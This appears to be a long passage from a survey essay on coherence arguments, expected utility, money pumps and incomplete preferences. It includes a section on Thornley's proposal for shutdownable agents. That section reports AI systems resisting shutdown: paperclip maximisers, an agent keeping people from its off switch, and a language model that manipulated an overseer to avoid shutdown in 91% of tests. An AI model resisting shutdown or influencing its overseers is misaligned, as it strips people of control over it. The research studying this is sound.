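Gustafsson defends each of the four axioms with a money-pump argument, but some of these arguments depend on others. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence, in the form that the expected utility theorem needs, assumes completeness and transitivity, and his argument for continuity assumes the other three axioms. So if his argument for completeness fails, his full defence of the other axioms fails too.

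The pumps also share some assumptions about the agent:

- It knows all the offers in advance and reasons backwards from the last one.
- If it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X when X comes with some small enough cost.
- When it chooses, it considers only what it can still get, and not the offers it has refused or the plans it has made.

Without the last of these, a resolute courier could stick to a plan to refuse all three offers, keeping both its fast pass and its credits. It would first have to settle on the fast road, which is awkward because for each road there is another that it prefers. Gustafsson objects that at the third offer, this courier would turn down a free pass that it preferred to its own. If it changed its preferences to fit the plan, it would give up the circular preferences that it was trying to protect.

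This is a serious objection to resoluteness as a standard of rational choice. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because an engineer could write a program that keeps to its plans. Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute agent with circular preferences, provided the agent can choose among all the options at once, but he denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

The argument for continuity is weak even if we grant every assumption. The courier would violate continuity if it preferred a certain late delivery to any gamble with some chance of no delivery, however small. It would then pay 1 credit to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the parcel, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion chance. A trader could collect this fee for removing almost no risk. But the fee still buys a little safety, so the courier isn't guaranteed to lose, and Gustafsson calls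 his argument only "almost a money-pump argument".

He also describes an agent that prefers whichever lottery has the lower chance of the worst outcome, and looks at the next-worst outcome only to break ties. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, and no money pump can lead it to a sure loss, but no utility function represents its preferences. This is a counterexample to the first premise, unless we count paying a fixed amount for a tiny reduction in risk as a failing.

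The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that advanced AI would avoid such payments. A system that aims to reduce suffering and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad might pay to reduce any chance of it. He suggests either assuming continuity to keep the model simple or using a model of choice that doesn't require it.

### Whether any theorem supports the first premise

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider the coherence argument weaker than AI researchers have often presumed. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who attacked the first premise in 2023. Writers on AI often support it by citing "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that agents are liable to follow dominated strategies unless they maximise expected utility. Thornley went through the results they cite and concluded that no such theorem exists.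 The main ones are these:

| Result | What it assumes | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Probabilities are given | Preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if they maximise expected utility |
| Savage's theorem | Preferences over acts satisfy his axioms | The agent maximises expected utility, with probabilities that come from its preferences |
| Dutch book argument | The agent bets at odds that match its degrees of belief | A bookmaker can guarantee a profit if and only if those beliefs break the laws of probability |
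| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some positive probabilities |

The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage connect axioms to expected utility, but they don't show that violating the axioms leads to losses. That claim needs a separate argument, such as the one Gustafsson gives.

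A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable but that together guarantee it a loss. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an agent gives a coin a 0.6 chance of landing heads and a 0.7 chance of landing tails. Someone offers it 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for one apple. The agent values the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it accepts and loses 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

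He uses a similar method for conditional probability. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 0.6, and wind a probability of 0.7 if it rains, but gives rain and wind together only 0.2 instead of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. A bookmaker can sell the agent ten tickets on rain at $0.60 each, and ten on wind at $0.70 each with a refund if it stays dry. The bookmaker also buys ten tickets on rain and wind together from the agent at $0.20 each. Each winning ticket pays $1, so the bookmaker makes $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, with or without wind.

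But these arguments restrict only the agent's beliefs. The courier could have perfectly consistent probabilities and still have circular preferences among its three roads.

The complete class theorem, proved by the statistician Abraham Wald, comes closest to what the argument needs. Suppose that a bet on a coin toss costs $1 and pays $3 if it wins, and that the agent's utility is its net gain in dollars. Betting on heads is worth 2 if the coin lands heads and −1 if it lands tails, betting on tails is worth the reverse, and not betting is worth 0. Neither bet alone beats not betting in both cases, but picking one of the two bets with equal probability yields 0.5 on average however the coin lands, so not betting is dominated. Not betting is also never the best option, whatever probability the agent gives to heads. Betting on heads is undominated, and it is the best option for any agent that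 thinks heads more likely than tails.

Wald's theorem extends this match between undominated policies and probabilities to more complicated decisions. Like the example, it assumes that each result has a number and that these numbers can be averaged when the agent chooses at random. The theorem supplies probabilities for an agent whose preferences are already orderly enough to have such numbers, but it gives no reason to expect an agent's preferences to be complete or transitive.

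Yudkowsky calls Wald's theorem the real argument for expected utility but admits he can't reduce it to a simple demonstration. He describes the examples in his Arbital article as "more like intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist".

One of several replies from Thornley's critics was a small theorem by the AI researcher Rohin Shah. Suppose we know how much an agent would pay to move from any situation to any other. If it never loses money overall by moving through a series of situations and back to the first, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but it rules out only cycles, which is much weaker than a proof that the agent maximises expected utility. It also assumes completeness, as Shah acknowledged, because the agent has a price for every move.

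Shah also argued that plain-English summaries of theorems always leave out some conditions. He saw little harm in the usual wording, because Wald's theorem supports the first premise for agents with complete and transitive preferences. Thornley thought the omission mattered, because completeness and transitivity are a large part of what the argument is meant to establish. Yudkowsky replied that traders could exploit incomplete preferences too, since an agent with no preference between two things shouldn't object to swapping them in either direction. Thornley answered that such an agent can protect itself by remembering what it has already turned down.

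Thornley is right that none of the cited theorems proves the first premise. But some of Gustafsson's money pumps don't rely on completeness, including those above for circular preferences and for both versions of the Allais choices. An agent with preferential gaps can therefore still be exploited if it also has circular preferences or makes Allais's choices, provided that it reasons backwards and isn't resolute.

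### Whether capable agents would avoid exploitation

Even if every departure from expected utility were exploitable, capable agents might not remove them all. *AI prediction case study 5*, an earlier critique of Omohundro, accepts that such departures are exploitable but denies that this must drive an AI to become an expected utility maximiser. Bales examines this step in detail. He grants that developers, competition between AI systems, and AIs that improve other AIs will all push towards greater competence, but argues that this pressure will remove exploitable preferences only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

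Bales thinks the benefits are smaller than they look. A pump can harm an agent only if somebody operates it, and that person has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right things to trade. In the courier's case, the trader needs passes for all three roads. Someone with the means and motive to exploit an AI could also lie to it, threaten it or use better information about a market, and coherent preferences don't protect against any of these. Bales points out that company boards face fierce competition and still decide by majority vote, which can give a board the same circular preferences as the courier, with three directors in place of the three criteria.

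Omohundro and Yudkowsky would reply that incoherence can harm an agent even if no one exploits it. In Omohundro's example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste time and energy driving in circles. Yudkowsky says the penny in his examples can stand for lost time. This weakens Bales's point about the rarity of exploiters, but the losses still occur only if the agent keeps facing its options in an unlucky order. An agent that never has to choose between the coast road and the fast road won't go round in circles, whether or not there is a trader.

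Removing incoherence also has drawbacks. It takes effort that could instead improve the system in other ways, such as its understanding of financial markets. Bales describes another drawback, which arises when an AI designs its own successor. Suppose the courier wants its successor to have no circular preferences, so it makes the successor prefer the fast road to the coast road. The successor will then pay to replace a coast pass with a fast one. But the courier prefers the coast road, so by the courier's standards the successor is paying for something worse.

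The biggest drawback of satisfying the axioms may be the computation it takes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara that, for some simple utility functions, an agent can work out choices that satisfy the axioms in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For a large class of other utility functions it can't, and the agent must either violate the axioms to approximately maximise its utility function, or satisfy them and fail to maximise that function even approximately.

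A courier choosing which parcels to load can take the most valuable ones if each parcel has a fixed value and there is room for a fixed number. But if each parcel's value depends on which others are on board, the courier has more than a billion possible loads to compare with just 30 parcels, and each extra parcel doubles the number. Shortcuts exist for some such problems, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that coherence isn't always the best use of limited resources. They acknowledge that the difficulty of comparing options would disappear if P = NP, the still open conjecture that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

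Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. However, he suggests that if an inconsistency is too hard for a powerful AI to avoid, humans will probably not be able to see it either, so we might do best to predict the AI as if it were coherent. This is a reasonable default for an AI that thinks much better than its observers, but it is less helpful for systems whose mistakes people can spot.

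Bales ends with a weaker version of the second premise, that competitive pressure will push AI systems towards coherence mainly in the situations they meet most often and those where somebody is likely to exploit them. A courier that buys road passes every day from traders who study its habits would probably lose its circular preferences among those roads. It might keep similar preferences among roads it has never used, since those preferences would cost it nothing.

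## Agents with incomplete preferences

Money pumps work on an agent with circular preferences because it prefers what it gets in each trade to what it gives up. An agent with incomplete preferences has no preference at all between some of its options, so it isn't obvious what a trader could make it do, or how to predict its behavior, since no utility function represents its preferences.

Savage's test for indifference, which adds a small bonus to one option, also detects preferential gaps. In Thornley's example, someone chooses between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. They may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. An indifferent person would then prefer the egg, so someone who still has no preference has a preferential gap.

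Giving two options equal utility can't represent a gap in an agent's preferences. If an agent has no preference between an album and an egg, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg, the album would need the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar. But the agent prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone, so those two need different utilities.

To predict such an agent, an observer also has to know what it does when it has no preference between two options. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, says that an agent lacks a preference if it would choose between the two at random. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, assumes instead that the agent keeps whichever option it already has. This difference accounts for some of the disagreement about these agents.

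### A loss the agent can avoid

Call the egg A, the album B, and the egg with a dollar to pay A−. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between the album and either of them. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a decision tree with two forks, which the agent can see from the start:

- At the first fork, the agent takes A and stops, or goes on.
- At the second fork, it takes B or A−.

The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may pass up A and go on to a choice between B and A−. It doesn't prefer B to A−, so it may then take A−. Doing both is a dominated strategy, because the agent ends with A− when it could have had A. An agent that tossed a coin at each choice would do this a quarter of the time.

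The agent can suffer this loss in the tree, but its preferences don't force it to. The courier with circular preferences lost credits because refusing to pay would have led to something it liked less. This agent could stop at the first fork or take the album at the second without acting against any preference. Taking the album isn't a loss, because the agent doesn't prefer the egg to it.

Thornley therefore suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that has passed up the egg will then refuse to pay a dollar for it, and will take the album instead. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance which trades it will be offered, and that it can work out what it would do at later choices. If it lacks the knowledge or the foresight, he attributes any loss to that lack rather than to its preferences.

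He also argues that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. It prefers Y to Z, but the policy rules out Y because Y is worse than X. By transitivity, Z is worse than X too. An agent with foresight would have taken X rather than leave itself only worse options, so the conflict can't arise.

This makes the policy easier to accept than the resolute courier's plan, which required the courier to refuse a pass it preferred. An agent with incomplete preferences uses the policy only to choose between options when it prefers neither. Gustafsson would still call resolute choice irrational, but Thornley replies that this hardly matters to someone building an AI system.

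### Petersen's rule

Sami Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed a general rule of this kind, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, and proved what it achieves. Whenever the agent has a choice, it does two things:

1. It discards every plan that is worse than another plan still open to it, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Among the plans that remain, it avoids any that was worse than a plan available earlier.

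At the second fork, step 1 leaves both the album and the egg with a dollar to pay. Step 2 removes the second option, because the agent could have had the egg earlier without paying. Step 2 only rules out plans from among those the agent already finds acceptable, so it never overrides a preference.

Petersen's proofs assume only that the agent's preferences never form a cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Then even an agent that never looks ahead can't be forced into a sure loss when it faces no uncertainty. An agent must look ahead and use both steps to avoid losses that its preferences merely permit and to avoid missing sure gains.

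The guarantee covers agents that plan in different ways. An agent that makes a new plan at every decision point is safe as long as the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent is safe even without that condition, so the result extends to a version of Newcomb's problem. But a sophisticated agent needs step 2, and Petersen proves that step 1 alone can leave it worse off than necessary. A resolute agent is safe because it never carries out a plan that looked inferior at the start.

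### A committee with vetoes

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth considers an agent that prefers a pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain cheese, and a pizza with both to either. It won't swap pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. It behaves like a committee of two in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a swap. Wentworth shows that such a committee can represent any preferences over a finite set of options, provided they contain no cycles. Each member maximises its own utility function, and the number of members needed depends on how the preferences order the options.

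Under this model, an observer predicting an agent's choices needs to look at its history as well as its options. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders won't spontaneously give their wealth to each other, so how the market responds to an offer depends on which traders have become rich. He argued that such a market could be impossible to exploit and still have no utility function.

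Nate Soares persuaded him that this was a mistake. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the members of a committee gain by making a deal that completes its preferences. They imagine sharing a pizza, with these utilities:

| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. They could agree in advance to give up these two vetoes.

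For example, suppose they are equally likely to start with mushroom or anchovy. Someone offers them anchovy if they start with mushroom, and pepperoni if they start with anchovy. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth 1.5 to John and 2 to David on average. Without the vetoes, they still end with anchovy half the time, but the other half they get pepperoni instead of mushroom, which raises the average to 2 for John and 2.5 for David.

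If anchovy were offered only a fifth of the time, the same deal would leave David with 1.7, and he would refuse it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the deal random. If David gives up his veto with probability one-fifth, anchovy is as likely as before, and both members gain 0.1.

They generalise this to any agent that prefers A to B but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent can fill in its missing preferences at random in some way that makes a better option more likely and a worse one less likely. Preferences without this pattern already fit a utility function. They conclude that an agent with missing preferences has a reason to commit itself to more complete ones, and will keep doing so until it maximises utility.

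Thornley answered that the deal helps only because the committee is short-sighted. It judges each swap separately, so it turns down anchovy even when pepperoni would follow. An agent with incomplete preferences wouldn't need the deal if it had foresight, because it would accept the anchovy to get the pepperoni. Without foresight, it wouldn't notice what it had missed and would have no reason to change.

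Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that it is odd for their committee to be short-sighted when it trades but far-sighted when it makes the deal. They suggest that this could be realistic if a designer, evolution or a training process sets the preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts that a designer might do this, but points out that completing the preferences helps only if some sequences of offers are more likely than others. Suppose a short-sighted agent has to pick A or B, and that half the time picking A leads to an improved B, while the other half of the time picking B leads to an improved A. The agent then misses an improvement half the time, whichever option the designer makes it prefer.

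Wentworth replied that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Suppose that taking the album gives an even chance of a later offer to swap it for the egg plus a dollar. Another critic thought that keeping the egg would then be a mistake, because the agent could take the album and accept the swap if the offer came. It would end up with either the egg plus a dollar, which is better than the egg, or the album, which is no worse than the egg.

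Thornley's answer depends on the difference between "no worse" and "at least as good". The album isn't at least as good as the egg, because the agent can't rank them. He also pointed out that treating "no worse" as good enough leads to circular preferences. Consider three tickets for a draw with three equally likely results:

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket X | egg plus $1 | album | egg |
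| Ticket Y | egg | egg plus $1 | album |
| Ticket Z | album | egg | egg plus $1 |

X is better than Y on result 1 and no worse on the others. Likewise, Y is better than Z on result 2, and Z is better than X on result 3. The critic's standard would therefore rank the tickets in a circle, although all three offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

Wentworth and Lorell have a good argument that a designer or training process might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent that often meets the same offers. They haven't shown that a far-sighted agent would complete its own preferences. But Thornley conceded that filling in a gap in its preferences doesn't lead an agent to do anything it currently disprefers, so an agent with gaps may have no reason to keep them.

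### Whether repeated choice closes the gaps

Once an agent following Thornley's policy has traded the egg for the album, it will always refuse to pay a dollar to trade back. It now behaves as though it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar. Critics asked whether the agent was completing its preferences one decision at a time. Thornley replied that this would require the agent to face a wide enough range of choices, which might take a very long time or never happen.

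Petersen calls this process *trammelling*. He argues that it doesn't happen to an agent that knows its whole decision tree. His example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it picked the hay arbitrarily and its preferences haven't changed.

Some trammelling can happen if the agent discovers options it hadn't thought of. An agent that took the album without knowing about any later swap still has to refuse if someone unexpectedly offers it the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. But Petersen proves a limit on this when the options are eggs and albums with various sums of money attached, and the agent can compare eggs with eggs and albums with albums, but not eggs with albums. However many choices the agent has made, its choice between the best egg and the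 best album stays arbitrary. If the new branches lead only to options it already knew about, no trammelling happens.

Wentworth objected that this removes the problem only by definition. On his reading, Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as though it had complete preferences, so all the trammelling happens at once. He cared about the agent's *revealed* preferences, those shown by its behaviour. If an agent happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses its off switch, it might then work to keep people away from the switch.

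Petersen replied that an observer learns very little from a few choices. Suppose an agent can have the egg, the egg plus a dollar, or the album, and it takes the album one time and the egg plus a dollar the next. An observer could explain both choices by assuming that the agent values the album and the egg plus a dollar equally. But the observer would then expect it to take the album plus a dollar over the egg plus a dollar every time, and an agent with a gap in its preferences might still take the egg plus a dollar.

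When an agent with incomplete preferences has settled on a plan, an observer can often treat its preferences as complete until it has carried out the plan. Before the agent settles on a plan, or when it faces a new problem, the observer can rule out only the dominated plans. To narrow the prediction further, the observer needs to know how the agent chooses among the remaining plans.

Wentworth would want an agent with an off switch to use no resources to influence whether people press it, but still use resources to get better results in each case. He agreed that no ordinary expected utility maximiser behaves like this, because the behaviour shows a preferential gap. He saw it as an open question whether a capable agent could keep such a gap.

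### Gaps about the time of shutdown

Thornley's proposal is meant to produce agents that shut down when people press a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Complete preferences make this difficult. If an agent is exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one, any improvement to the long life gives it a reason to resist shutdown, and any improvement to the short life a reason to seek it.

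Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives of the same length, where a life is everything the agent does and encounters before shutdown. A million dollars would presumably close the gap between the egg and the album, but no improvement of any size should make the agent prefer a longer life to a shorter one.

Thornley says that an agent that picks at random between lives of different lengths won't choose at random whether to resist shutdown in the real world, because no action there makes one length certain. Resisting makes early shutdown less likely, but every length remains possible whether or not the agent resists. The agent is therefore choosing between two lotteries over the same lengths, and it can prefer one lottery to the other.

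He argues that a competent agent won't give anything up to shift probability between outcomes when it has no preference between them. If you are happy to let a wheel pick your free ice cream, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Likewise, a competent agent with no preference between a shorter and a longer life won't give anything up to make the longer one more likely.

Thornley tests this on an agent that wants only paperclips. Resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip but makes a second step of production much more likely:

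| | Total if it runs for one step | Total if it runs for two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised the expected number of paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each trajectory length. It would make one fewer paperclip by resisting in both cases, so it allows shutdown.

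With some further conditions, Thornley derives a rule for cases where one option is better for some lengths and worse for others. Let u(X | l) be the expected utility of lottery X if the agent's life has length l. For two lotteries with the same possible lengths, the agent chooses X over Y whenever

Σ u(X | l) > Σ u(Y | l), summing over the possible lengths l.

If utility is the number of paperclips, allowing shutdown scores 1 + 3 = 4 and resisting scores 0 + 2 = 2. This calculation is the expected utility formula without the probabilities of the different lengths, so the agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when shutdown comes. Thornley adds that the agent's preferences will be complete once it is in use, since all its options will then have the same possible lengths. An observer who knew its utilities for each length could therefore predict it almost as easily as they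 could predict an ordinary maximiser.

The argument assumes that the agent has to give up something it values to resist shutdown. If resisting brought extra paperclips no matter how long the agent lived, then under the same rule, the agent would resist.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the proposal makes agents less useful. He compares Thornley's agent to someone who reasons that not paying tax will leave them richer whether or not they go to jail, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley's answer to a similar example is that this reasoning goes wrong only for someone who prefers staying free to going to jail, and his agent has no such preference about the length of its life. That makes the agent consistent, but it is still less useful to its users, because it won't give up anything to run for longer even if doing so would let it do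 far more good.

Thorstad also questions whether the gaps are necessary. An agent with complete preferences might shut down on request because it cares about what people want, or because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would do harm. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes agents that treat evading a shutdown instruction as infinitely worse than failing at the task. Such agents violate continuity, the axiom for which the money-pump argument is weakest.

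### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley's training method puts an agent through the same small task many times and reduces its reward if it keeps choosing the same length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The task is a *gridworld*, a small board on which the agent collects coins and can press a button to delay shutdown. On run number i, a coin of value c earns

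λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of possible lengths, and m is the most that it could collect in a life of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, repeating the first run's length on the second run multiplies the reward by about 0.95, and switching multiplies it by about 1.05. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, proved that the best policy under this scheme chooses every length equally often and collects as much as possible for each. Simple agents trained in a single gridworld learned to do roughly this.

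Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained neural networks with the method and tested them in 200 gridworlds not used in training. They measured how evenly the agents chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same one to 1 for an even split between two. Ordinarily trained agents scored 0, and agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75. The new agents also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they chose, 74% compared with 64% to 67% for the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the new agents from fitting the training gridworlds too closely. The coin share doesn't count the coins an agent misses by choosing a shorter life, which is the loss that concerns Thorstad.

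They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the best long option 436 times and the best short option 564 times. The same model with ordinary training chose the best long option every time.

In another test, the model could avoid shutdown by influencing a human overseer. It did so in 91% of cases after ordinary training and in 47% after the new training. The drop is large, but 47% is also about what we would expect from a model choosing between two options at random. Thornley predicts that a competent agent with these gaps would never give anything up to resist shutdown, not that it would resist half as often. To test that prediction, researchers would have to give trained agents uncertain choices in which resisting means giving something up. Cullen and colleagues leave such experiments to future work.

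## Why any behaviour fits some utility function

Even if capable agents choose as if they were maximising expected utility, this alone doesn't predict anything they will do, because every behaviour maximises the expectation of some utility function.

### A utility function made to fit

Take a robot that lies on the floor and twitches. Let π be its policy, and suppose for now that π never picks at random. Give every complete history h the following utility:

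u(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one that π gives, and 0 otherwise.

A robot that follows π is certain to produce a history worth 1, so EU(π) = 1. Any policy that might act differently at some point has some chance of producing a history worth 0, so its expected utility is lower. The twitching robot therefore maximises expected utility, and so does a courier that drives in circles all day.

Random behaviour also fits a utility function, but more loosely. If the courier tosses a coin each morning to pick its road, we can assign utility 1 to every history that the coin might produce. Tossing the coin is then optimal, but taking the fast road every day is too, so we can't predict the coin toss from the utility function.

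We can also fit any behaviour by adjusting the agent's beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) treats an agent as trying to succeed at least once in an environment it may be wrong about. For any deterministic policy, the paper constructs an environment in which a single departure from the policy makes success permanently impossible. The courier that drives in circles could therefore have the ordinary goal of delivering its parcel, but believe that any other route would destroy the parcel.

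The same freedom can hide the losses from a money pump. The courier with circular preferences paid 3 credits and got its original pass back, which is a loss if it cares only about passes and credits. If it cares about whole histories, it may have wanted to make those three swaps. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) compares this to paying for a flight to Paris and then for a flight home, which leaves the traveller in the same place with less money but doesn't mean the airline exploited them.

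### Shah's conclusion and the replies to it

Rohin Shah used this construction against a common argument for expecting danger from AI. According to that argument, a superintelligent AI will maximise expected utility and will therefore pursue some goal with great force. Shah rejects this inference. He calls behaviour *goal-directed* if it intuitively looks aimed at a result. The robot's twitching doesn't, and neither does the behaviour of an agent that always picks the option labelled "A". A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible would try to avoid breaking down, which the robot that merely twitches doesn't do.

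Shah thinks people will probably build goal-directed AI, but he bases this on what people want and how they train AI systems, not on the coherence theorems. One critic replied that training would remove agents that run in circles, since it usually scores agents on later results. This is a good reason to expect goal-directed AI, but it depends on a fact about training that doesn't follow from any coherence theorem.

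Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, agreed that the theorems don't show that an agent has goals, but she doubted Yudkowsky had meant to claim this. She read his argument as starting with an agent that already has goals and concluding that expected utility is the right way to model it. She accepted that even this conclusion is empty unless something restricts the utility function, and suggested looking for better assumptions.

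Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, asks when it is a good idea to model a system as an expected utility maximiser. To predict the twitching robot, we could write a program that repeatedly prints "twitch", or one that simulates the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement and picks the movement with the highest utility. The simulation would be far longer and no more accurate. A chess program's code, however, would take far too long to work through by hand, but we can often guess its next move by asking what would help it win. Fernandez calls a system goal-directed if treating it as a maximiser is the best or shortest way to predict it. He adds that a utility function fitted to the robot's behaviour can't predict that behaviour in advance, because we have to know what the robot does before we can write the function.

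Shah objected that many people's best model of their laptop is that it wants something, yet their laptops aren't about to take over the world. This is a problem for anyone who wants to infer danger from Fernandez's definition. It is less of a problem for prediction, because the right predictive model can reasonably depend on what the observer knows. But the definition helps little with a system that nobody has observed, since finding the best model requires comparing models with the system's behaviour.

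Grace objects that Shah's argument concerns only what is possible. Pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. In one example, an assistant program offers to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for something no better than the $5 membership. Some utility function fits this sequence. But if the program chooses by weighing membership quality against money, and weighs them differently each time, it wastes money it values. The program or its makers would then have a reason to fix the inconsistency.

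Grace also imagines two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy sitting there, while the couple in the second can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple agree.

Grace expects agents to resolve such conflicts with small adjustments. An agent that sometimes values a red ball at ten blue balls and sometimes at fifteen would probably settle on about twelve, and would be unlikely to develop a desire for one exact sequence of trades. It would then waste less and more effectively pursue what it already valued. She doesn't know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people still make Allais's choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) also says the pressure depends on the AI having some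 goals to begin with. Grace's argument is therefore a reason to expect agents with goals to pursue them more consistently, subject to the drawbacks Bales described, but not to expect the twitching robot to acquire goals.

### Restrictions that allow predictions

To predict anything from expected utility, an observer has to limit which utility functions and beliefs they consider for the agent, and each limit excludes some agents that could exist.

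One possible restriction is to let utility depend only on the final state of the world, not on how it got there. The courier that bought back its own pass ended in the state where it began, but with 3 fewer credits. If it prefers more credits to fewer, no utility function over final states can make this better than refusing every swap. The observer still has to assume that the courier values credits, because indifference between all states is consistent with any behaviour. The restriction also excludes ordinary goals about how things happen, such as keeping a promise or delivering parcels without breaking the speed limit.

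Another option is to penalise complicated utility functions. Suppose the courier's choices between two roads on 1,000 mornings follow no pattern. A utility function that fits them exactly has to list them, which takes about 1,000 bits, as many as the record of the choices, and it gives no prediction for the next morning. A preference for early delivery takes a few lines to describe and applies to every morning, so it can score better even if it fits a record slightly less well. However, the penalty counts against the correct utility function when an agent's goals really are complicated, as human values may be. The length of a description also depends on the language we write it in.

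Restricting the agent's goals isn't enough if its beliefs can be anything, as the circling courier shows. We could assume that the agent's beliefs match its surroundings, but this would exclude mistaken agents, such as Levine's pizza drone, which has the wrong map.

### Why choices don't separate beliefs from desires

An observer who doesn't know what the courier believes or wants sees it take the shortcut, which risks no delivery, over a route that is certain to deliver late. If on-time delivery is worth 1 and no delivery is worth 0, the courier takes the shortcut when its probability of arriving on time is higher than its utility for late delivery. It would make the same choice whether it gave the shortcut a 0.5 chance of working and valued late delivery at 0.4, or gave the shortcut a 0.7 chance and valued late delivery at 0.6.

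Savage could derive both beliefs and utilities because he started from the agent's preferences over every act. McGregor and colleagues give their observer only the agent's behaviour, but this covers how the agent would respond to any series of inputs. Many combinations of beliefs and goals still fit that behaviour, and they can be of very different kinds, whereas the utility functions that fit Savage's preferences differ only in scale and zero point.

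Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming what the agent believes. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program infers from an agent's behaviour what reward the agent is seeking. It usually has information about the environment, and assumes that the agent chooses well apart from random errors.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses well. They divide an agent into a *reward function* and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the agent's rationality and biases.

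For example, suppose the courier takes the fast road when the traffic report is clear and the slow road when there is a jam. Let the reward function R be 1 for doing this and −1 for doing the opposite. At least three descriptions fit the courier:

| Description | Reward for what it does | Reward for the opposite | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | −1 | Picks the highest reward |
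| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| No preferences | 0 | 0 | Fast road if clear, slow road if jammed, whatever the reward |

Watching the courier for longer won't help us choose between the three descriptions, since they all give the same action every morning. Any reward function fits any policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that policy. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that someone who tries to help an agent by maximising an inferred reward can't rule out a result at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

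People usually choose between theories that fit the same evidence by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Two minus signs turn a program for the rational courier into one for the anti-rational courier, so their lengths are almost equal. The description without preferences needs little more than the policy itself. Any planner and reward function that fit the courier together generate its policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The description without preferences is therefore always close to the simplest.

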